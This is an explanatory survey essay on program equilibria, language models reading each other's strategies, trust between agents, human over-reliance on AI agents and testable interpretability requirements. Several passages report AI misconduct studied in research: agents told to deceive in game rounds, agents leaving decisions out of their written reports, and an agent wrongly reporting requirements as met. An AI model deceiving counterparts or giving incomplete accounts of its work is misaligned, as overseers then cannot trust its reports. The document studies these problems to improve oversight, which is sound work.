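Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what the other program will do if it is a large neural network. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a program that only has to run the other one. With a small probability, ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move.

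When two such programs meet, one simulation can start another, but each has a probability ε of stopping the chain by cooperating. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. If a program always defected, its opponent would cooperate only 5% of the time, and it would score 1.15 on average, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

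This method only requires that each program can run the other, which is level 2 on Shen's ladder of access. It doesn't extend easily to three players, because each program would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many layers of simulation to run.

### Readable programs that surprise their readers

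Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, used this result to compare two simple programs. The strict program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and the lenient one cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect.

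| Programs, with long proof searches | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strict against strict | Both cooperate |
| Lenient against lenient | Both defect |
| Strict against lenient | Strict defects, lenient cooperates |

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two strict programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the programs' searches for a proof would fail and that both would defect. Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate instead, because their prediction of cooperation is self-fulfilling. The lenient program seems nicer, but two of them defect, because the theorem works just as well for proofs of defection and makes that prediction self-fulfilling too.

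When a strict program plays a lenient one, the strict program defects and the lenient one cooperates. This was an open question until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) settled it with a computer-checked proof. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. The paper uses a proof system in which swapping the two words turns any proof into another of the same length, so the programs must make opposite choices. The strict program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

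The length limit on the proof search can also change the result. A lenient program that considers only proofs of up to 10 characters can't prove even that an always-defecting program will defect, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

These programs are only a few lines long, and the audiences had a complete description of them, but almost nobody could predict what they would do without knowing the right theorem. Reading an agent's code may therefore not be enough to predict how it will deal with another agent that is also reading its code.

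The strict program gives developers a reason to write code that others can analyse, because it defects against programs whose code is too complex for its proof search, even if they would have cooperated.

### What has to be true for this to work

The proof-based results depend on readable code, and companies may have reasons not to share theirs. Oesterheld mentions stock trading, where a firm doesn't want competitors to know how its trading program works.

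The players also need assurance that the code they see is the code that will run. Otherwise, the airline could show the refund agent a cooperative program and run one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, then players who don't pick their programs at random can reach only the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. An agent that learns about another only by testing it has the same problem, because the other can behave differently on any input outside the test.

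Finally, the programs need enough computing power. The time needed to search through possible proofs in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that two programs could finish almost immediately if they tried the right proof first. So far, results in practice have been less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programmers could submit any program, and each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

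### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can analyse code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on programs that involve chance. The test used only one kind of partner, so it doesn't show whether the models could predict how a program would treat a partner that defects.

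The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair wrote new programs ten times, and before each rewrite, each copy could see the other's last program and the results so far. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

In the first round, many of the programs examined their opponent's code while playing. Later programs did this much less and relied more on the opponent's moves. Between rounds, the models still adapted to what they had seen, and only about 10% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. When the game repeats, observing the opponent's past moves can apparently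 replace much of the code reading.

Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but didn't do much better than them. But in simulations of which types would spread through a population, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In its game, one player reads the other's strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally with them or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

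Players gained about five times as much from receiving a share as they lost by giving one. A player whose strategy was misread as selfish could therefore lose a lot, so players had a reason to write clearly. But Claude applied every strategy as written, so no player could show one strategy and follow another. Real companies would still need a way to prevent that.

### Coordinating without reading code

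Agents can sometimes predict each other through a shared convention. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road don't need to understand each other if both know to keep left. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes tit for tat as a norm of this kind that can support cooperation in repeated games.

Agents that train together often develop conventions that agents trained separately don't share. Hu and colleagues illustrated this in a 2020 paper on a training method called Other-Play. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Partners who train together can settle on any of the nine, but two agents from separate training runs might settle on different ones. If each of the nine is equally likely, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever,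 the only one with a different payoff. Other-Play leads agents to this choice by shuffling the labels of interchangeable options during training, so that arbitrary conventions stop working.

The same problem occurs with human partners. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues reported that agents trained with copies of themselves on a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked did much worse when they played with people. Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a variety of partners, including some that were only partly trained, and it worked better with people it had never played with. Varied training partners help an agent adapt to strangers, but a partner unlike any of them may still confuse it.

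Agents may also cooperate because they believe they are alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

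Some models treated the score as the probability, s, that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With Oesterheld's payoffs, cooperating would then earn 3s on average and defecting would earn 1, so cooperating would earn more if s were above one third. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reasoning also depends on an accurate score, and some models cooperated in response to scores that were only random noise. A dishonest agent might be able to exploit such models by falsely claiming to be similar to them.

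### How agents come to trust a teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026), language models had to decide whether to check a teammate's work. Four agents tried to escape a room by entering a four-part password. Each knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle and could see who had endorsed the other answers, but not the answers themselves. In each round, an agent could do nothing, pay one of its four coins to solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password freed everyone, but a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, the game killed one agent at random. Survivors of a successful escape kept their remaining coins.

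The reliance rule can help an agent decide when to check. Suppose an agent with 4 coins is about to volunteer and is unsure only about one teammate's answer, which is right with probability p. If it checks, it will escape with 3 coins, assuming it survives the extra round. If it doesn't, it will keep 4p coins on average, so it should skip the check if p is above 75%.

Three of the agents were copies of the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that determined when its answers were wrong. Chen measured trust as the drop in checking when the models could remember earlier games, compared with when they couldn't. The table shows the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which the scripted teammate was wrong.

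| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

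Most models kept checking more often when the teammate made one mistake in the first game, though it made no difference to Sonnet's average. Because this mistake came before the teammate had any record, it mostly prevented trust from forming. To break trust that had already formed, Chen had the teammate fail in games 4 and 5, after three correct games. Opus then averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 when the teammate was always right.

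Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. A teammate with a clean record earned trust within a few games, but one that had failed regained it gradually, and most models did not fully trust it again within the 11 games. The timing of failures also mattered. When a teammate failed in the first two games, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate's puzzle, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5, even though the second failure was then more recent.

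Agents that checked everything often failed through indecision. In the games with an unreliable teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time. The penalty for not volunteering caused 99% of its deaths. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks per game and survived 84% of the time. This game penalizes delay heavily, so constant checking could work better where delay does less harm. Each combination of model and failure schedule also had only five to ten runs, and Flash may have done badly for reasons other than distrust.

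The agents tracked their teammate's record but couldn't see its reasoning or code. They had to infer its mistakes from conflicting endorsements and from volunteers who died. One Opus agent justified its trust by writing that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust extrinsic. It worked while the teammate kept behaving as before, but nothing the agents could see would have warned them of its first mistake after a run of correct answers.

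## Whether a clearer view of an agent leads people to rely on it correctly

In the escape-room game, an agent could fail by checking its teammate's work too much or too little. People who supervise agents can fail in the same two ways. Designers hope to reduce both risks by showing people more of what an agent is doing and why.

### Predicting, trusting and relying

A clearer view of an agent may help people predict it, make them trust it more, or help them rely on it only when they should. Only the last protects them from the agent's mistakes, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A clerk may know that a refund agent rejects every claim made after 30 days and still not notice that one of those claims deserved an exception. If the clerk reports trusting the agent more, that doesn't show whether the agent is reliable.

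To measure reliance, researchers need cases in which they know whether the agent is right. Suppose the clerk reviews 100 of the agent's recommendations.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 cases) | 72 | 8 |
| Advice is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 8 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, here 12/20, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject, here 8/80, or 10%. If each claim can only be paid or refused, the clerk is right in 80 cases, 72 where they accept right advice and 8 where they reject wrong advice, which is as many as the agent would have got right alone.

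Now suppose the agent starts giving reasons, and the clerk accepts 78 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 82%, but over-reliance rises to 80%. The clerk wrongly rejects six fewer recommendations and wrongly accepts four more, so the reasons help overall only if a wrong acceptance does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Researchers who measured only accuracy would miss this trade-off.

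Accepting advice is also not quite the same as relying on it, because the clerk might have reached the same decision alone. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer both before and after they see the advice. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, define as

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer).

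Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored it, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. A high weight indicates over-reliance only when the advice is bad.

### Experiments with models that give advice

Before agents became common, researchers studied people who took advice from a model on one decision at a time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some people could see how it weighted each feature, while others saw only its estimate.

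People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates any more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from how odd the apartment was. The disadvantage largely went away when the researchers pointed out the unusual features.

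*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help when people and the AI are about equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues thought earlier studies had made explanations look better than they were. In many of those studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that led people to agree with it more often would have improved their results. The new study used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

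If people accept explanations without much thought, making them think first might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing one ingredient. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. These three designs reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it, and they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

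*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who skip an explanation may be making a sensible choice, because an explanation saves them no effort if checking it is as hard as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. Explanations made little difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance. In hard mazes, explanations that people could check quickly reduced it. Over-reliance also fell when people stood to earn more for a correct answer.

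*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that better performer, combinations lost most on decisions and tended to gain on tasks that involved creating something. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like a current agent.

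Later work with language models found the same tendency to accept explained answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

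### Agents that share their intentions

An agent that acts alongside a person can show its intentions instead of explaining a recommendation. *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) tested this with 60 people who played a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each played 50 rounds of 50 seconds with an agent that followed a simple planning program. Half could see the agent's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement.

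People who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more and thought it contributed more to the team. They also pressed fewer keys, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Le Guillou and colleagues follow earlier research in treating perceived contribution as a sign of willingness to delegate, so their evidence about delegation is partly indirect.

The display changed people's impression of the agent's contribution more than it changed the contribution. Across all players, those who scored higher tended to be more active themselves and to have a lower opinion of the agent's contribution. Le Guillou and colleagues infer that people did better in this game by acting on their own than by trying to coordinate with the agent. If so, the people who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more without good reason, although this did not measurably lower their scores.

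Explanations can have a similar effect in recommendation systems. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), a dissertation at the University of Illinois, reports two experiments, with 526 and 529 people, that varied whether a system explained its recommendations, how much control people had over it, and how good the recommendations were. Explanations and control, which designers often add to win trust, could lead to over-trust. Less reliable recommendations reduced the problem by giving people more occasion to use their own judgement. This suggests that visible mistakes keep people alert in a way that explanations don't.

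### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers are among the heaviest users of agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct.

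Only 20% of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did, and most found supervision demanding even when agents had reduced their workload. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Even so, 11 of the 21 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones.

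Their worry about subtle bugs is justified, according to an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

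People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there was a result, so the over-reliance rate was about 61%. For 34 of the 43 faults they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Skill in Python helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixing 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

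People improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A failed check also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

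### Clearer records of an agent's work

A long record of an agent's actions is hard to read, and better displays save time. With the interface in *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds using a standard display. The interface helped them understand the agent's actions faster, but this result doesn't show whether they would have been better at deciding when to accept the agent's work.

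Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested that decision directly. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots. Their new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged four of the agent's answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The averages in the paper imply the following counts.

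| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting the occasional right answer. Over-reliance stayed at 46%. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. When they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study was small, so these differences are uncertain, and a larger one could still find a modest effect on over-reliance.

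People often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier study by the same group, people found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's process than with the other two new displays. The errors were in details that were easy to overlook in a tidy overview.

### Decisions nobody asked the agent to make

An agent can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. In an example from *Agentic Path Maps*, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the price against the website and buys the tickets, then has to pay a surcharge at the door. Reading the agent's steps more carefully might not have helped, because the teacher didn't know that residence mattered.

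Agents may not report such choices at all. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) compares the code with the written reports in 223 data analyses, 204 of them by AI. Around 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the report.

The *Agentic Path Maps* study, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether people rely less on an agent's result when they can see what else it might have done. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, each considered two questions, one of which was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Experts had identified several reasonable ways to analyse the data, whose results ranged from positive to negative. Participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result for one question, and three or nine analyses side by side for the other.

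When people saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. On their own, they rarely thought of other ways to do the analysis. But the extra analyses added about 138 seconds to each question, or about 46 minutes a day for someone who reviewed 20 results, and people found the work more mentally demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit, so a small sample may be the better choice.

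The questions had no agreed right answer, so the researchers counted a large move towards an extreme result as over-reliance. They could not measure under-reliance. If the extreme result had been correct, the same display might have led people to discount it.

Another approach is to show the agent's choices while there is still time to change them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar. As an agent builds a web application or generates a video, the panel lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions, but can't change the agent's work.

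Sixteen people used agents with and without the panel. With it, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, and while the agent was still working, six noticed decisions they didn't want. Their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7 with the panel. Five said its novelty had added to their interest, so that interest may fade. Many also paid more attention to the panel than to the code. Since another AI model writes the panel's contents, they may have moved their reliance from one system to another. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted fewer bad decisions with the panel.

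Seeing more of what an agent did does not always take more effort. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace for researchers who come back to an agent after hours of unattended work. It shows which directions the agent pursued and which it ruled out, and links each result to the decisions behind it. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better than with a standard workspace, and that their workload was substantially lower. These self-ratings do not show whether anyone caught more mistakes.

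### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers design agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. The user has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge each action it proposes. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can review them, and keeps sending permission requests. After enough of these requests, people approve them without paying much attention.

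People also lose practice at the work they hand over, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals teach later agents that poor work is acceptable, because developers commonly train models on people's responses. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and help users keep track of what is happening. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to notice fatigue and make sure they keep their skills.

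This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from self-reports. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skilled programmers caught more hidden faults, which supports one step of the argument, since programmers who lost that skill would then miss more faults. But people who often gave agents long tasks did no worse in that experiment than those who seldom did. That is weak evidence against the argument, because the experiment compared different people on one occasion. Researchers would need to follow the same supervisors for months to find out whether they get worse.

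### Why the results are mixed

The effort of checking explains some of the results well. People used explanations in hard mazes, where checking took less effort than solving the problem, and ignored them when checking saved no effort. Effort can also explain why developers trust passing tests. But it doesn't explain the Magentic-UI results. People spent about four minutes on each answer, could search the web, and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones. With the new display, they spent slightly longer on the errors they missed than on those they found.

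Explanations can also persuade people regardless of their content. That would explain why they increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice in the studies by Bansal and Kim, and why people who read GPT-4's explanations became much more confident but hardly any better at predicting it. A convincing explanation should change someone's mind only if the agent is less likely to give one when it is wrong. If an agent is right 80% of the time and sounds convincing in 90% of cases, whether it is right or wrong, the chance that it is right after a convincing explanation is still 80%.

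Suppose an agent is right in 80% of cases, and its explanation sounds convincing in 90% of those cases but in only 30% of the cases where it is wrong. A convincing explanation would then raise the chance that the agent is right from 80% to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or 92%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14), or 36%. People could rely on the agent more when its explanation is convincing and less when it isn't, which they can't sensibly do when every explanation sounds equally good.

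Many explanations fail because they leave out what the person needs to make the decision. The apartment model's weights didn't show that three bathrooms were odd for a one-bedroom apartment. A designer without a coding background found that Sidecar's explanations kept covering algorithms she had meant to leave to the agent, when she wanted to know where the spacing and the font had come from. In the Magentic-UI study, the researchers based the list of completed requirements on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick for any requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met.

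This seems the best explanation for the failures with agents, because neither more effort nor more scepticism would reveal a fact that the display leaves out. It also fits the successes, because sources and alternative analyses both give people something to compare with the agent's answer. But the alternatives in the *Agentic Path Maps* study came from a list that experts had prepared. Most tasks have no such list, so the agent or another AI system would have to write one, and could leave out the one alternative that mattered to the user, as the teacher's agent left out the price for out-of-state children.

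## Turning interpretability into a requirement that can be tested

If a company orders delivery robots on the condition that they "shall be interpretable", neither the company nor the supplier can prove whether the robots comply, because the condition doesn't specify anything to measure. A record of everything an agent did can still leave out what its user needs to know. For example, the supplier could hand over a log of every sensor reading and say it had met the condition, while the company's staff still had no idea what a robot would do at a flooded crossing.

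### What the requirement has to specify

A buyer can avoid this problem by stating the requirement as a prediction that somebody has to get right. The contract needs to specify who predicts, what they predict, how far ahead, in which circumstances and how accurately. A supplier can exploit any detail it leaves out. If the contract doesn't specify who predicts, the supplier can test its own engineers. If it doesn't specify the circumstances, the supplier can test on empty pavements, where "it will keep going" is nearly always the right answer. If it doesn't specify how far ahead, a correct guess half a second before the robot moves will count.

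*Transparency in Agentic AI*, by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, sorts research on agents by what should be transparent, why, how, when and to whom, but none of these headings sets a level of accuracy.

A requirement for a delivery robot acting alone might read as follows (the figures are invented): "Before a trip, a depot supervisor with two hours' training views street scenes unlike any in the robot's training or tests. The supervisor shall correctly predict, in at least 80% of the scenes, whether the robot will continue, wait, take another route or call for help."

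For a driver-assistance system, the requirement might say that a licensed driver who is watching the road shall be able to predict, at least five seconds ahead, whether the car will hold its lane, change course, slow down or stop assisting. The driver's predictions shall be right at least 95% of the time, including at roadworks and on roads with worn markings.

| | Delivery robot | Driver assistance |
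|---|---|---|
| Observer | Trained supervisor at the depot | Any licensed driver |
| Time available | Minutes or hours before the trip | Seconds |
| Remedy | Choose another route or send a person | Steer or brake |
| Likely result of a wrong prediction | A stranded robot or a late parcel | A crash |

The supervisor has time to study a map or query the robot's software. Once the robot has left, the supervisor may be unable to reach it, as could have happened to robotaxis when San Francisco's power cut took down mobile networks. The driver has no time to read an explanation, so the warning has to come through the wheel, a sound or a simple display. Five seconds is 150 metres at motorway speed, and the figure has to suit slow drivers as well as average ones. Pedestrians near the robot have no training and can only step aside, so the buyer would need a separate requirement for them.

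### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, cover how well people must understand the systems it classes as high-risk. The first, *Article 13* (European Commission), requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must give its accuracy, the measure used, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can help explain its output.

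The second, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 13 requires disclosure of the system's accuracy but not of how accurately anyone can predict its behavior. Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must notice a problem or how many problems they must catch. Its only number is the two people who must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before the deployer acts on it. Neither article clearly rules out a display like the one in the Magentic-UI study, which left over-reliance unchanged.

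Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Those standards could eventually provide some of the missing measurements.

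The two articles may never apply directly to a delivery robot. If the robot counts as machinery, the same amendment puts it under the EU's machinery rules instead. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, and that these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

The engineering body IEEE has a transparency standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, which sets separate levels for different groups of people. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the groups as users, certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal cases, and the public. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which included these levels for robots.

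| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
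| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A buyer picks the levels that suit the risk. In one example, an imaginary company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and leaves out the question-answering functions, because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. It chooses level 3 for accident investigators.

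Level 4 for users comes closest to what the depot supervisor needs. But the assessor checks only whether the robot has a what-if function, not how often the answers match what the robot later does. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, so false answers shouldn't qualify, but someone would have to test the answers to know which are false. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered what-if functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now give a fluent answer to almost any what-if question, so having the function proves less than it would have then. Compliance also requires only level 1 for a single group, which a suitable user manual would satisfy.

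### Rules for cockpits and cars

Aviation law comes closer to requiring predictability itself. The US federal regulation on equipment that pilots use in large aircraft, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, uses the same phrase.

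The rule sets no minimum for how often pilots must predict correctly. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, acknowledges that compliance with rules about human abilities is often "subject to interpretation". It recommends closer scrutiny of designs that are novel, complex or tightly linked to other systems. It also lets manufacturers assume that crews have trained on the equipment. A test based on that assumption would reveal little about pilots who don't know a system exists, like the first 737 MAX pilots, who didn't know about MCAS.

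Car makers can't assume such training. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. Under its original text, the car must notify the driver immediately when it detects that it has passed the limits of what the system can handle. When it detects that it is approaching a limit, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", but the text doesn't specify how many seconds that is. The regulation also acknowledges that rules can't guarantee that drivers understand the manufacturer's materials. A car can monitor a driver's hands and eyes but can't directly detect whether the driver is paying attention.

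The regulation is unusually explicit about which requirements inspectors can check. "The system shall" marks a requirement that must always be met, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" marks one that circumstances may make impossible to meet. "Shall be designed to" marks one that is hard to verify from performance, so inspectors mainly examine the design. The rules that drivers must stay engaged and be able to control what the system does both use "shall be designed to".

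Governments have kept extending the regulation without settling how well it works. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft that would let cars start manoeuvres themselves on ordinary roads, and sent it to a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that China's delegate asked for evidence that earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety problems. Norway's delegate worried that the draft would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

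### An acceptance test

The company buying delivery robots could measure what these rules do not specify. Its testers would prepare unusual street scenes the developer has never seen, such as a flooded crossing or a parade. They would run the finished software in each scene and note whether the robot continues, waits, takes another route or calls for help. They would then randomly split supervisors into two groups. Both groups would watch each scene up to the moment the robot must choose and predict its next action, but only one group would have the interface meant to make the robot interpretable.

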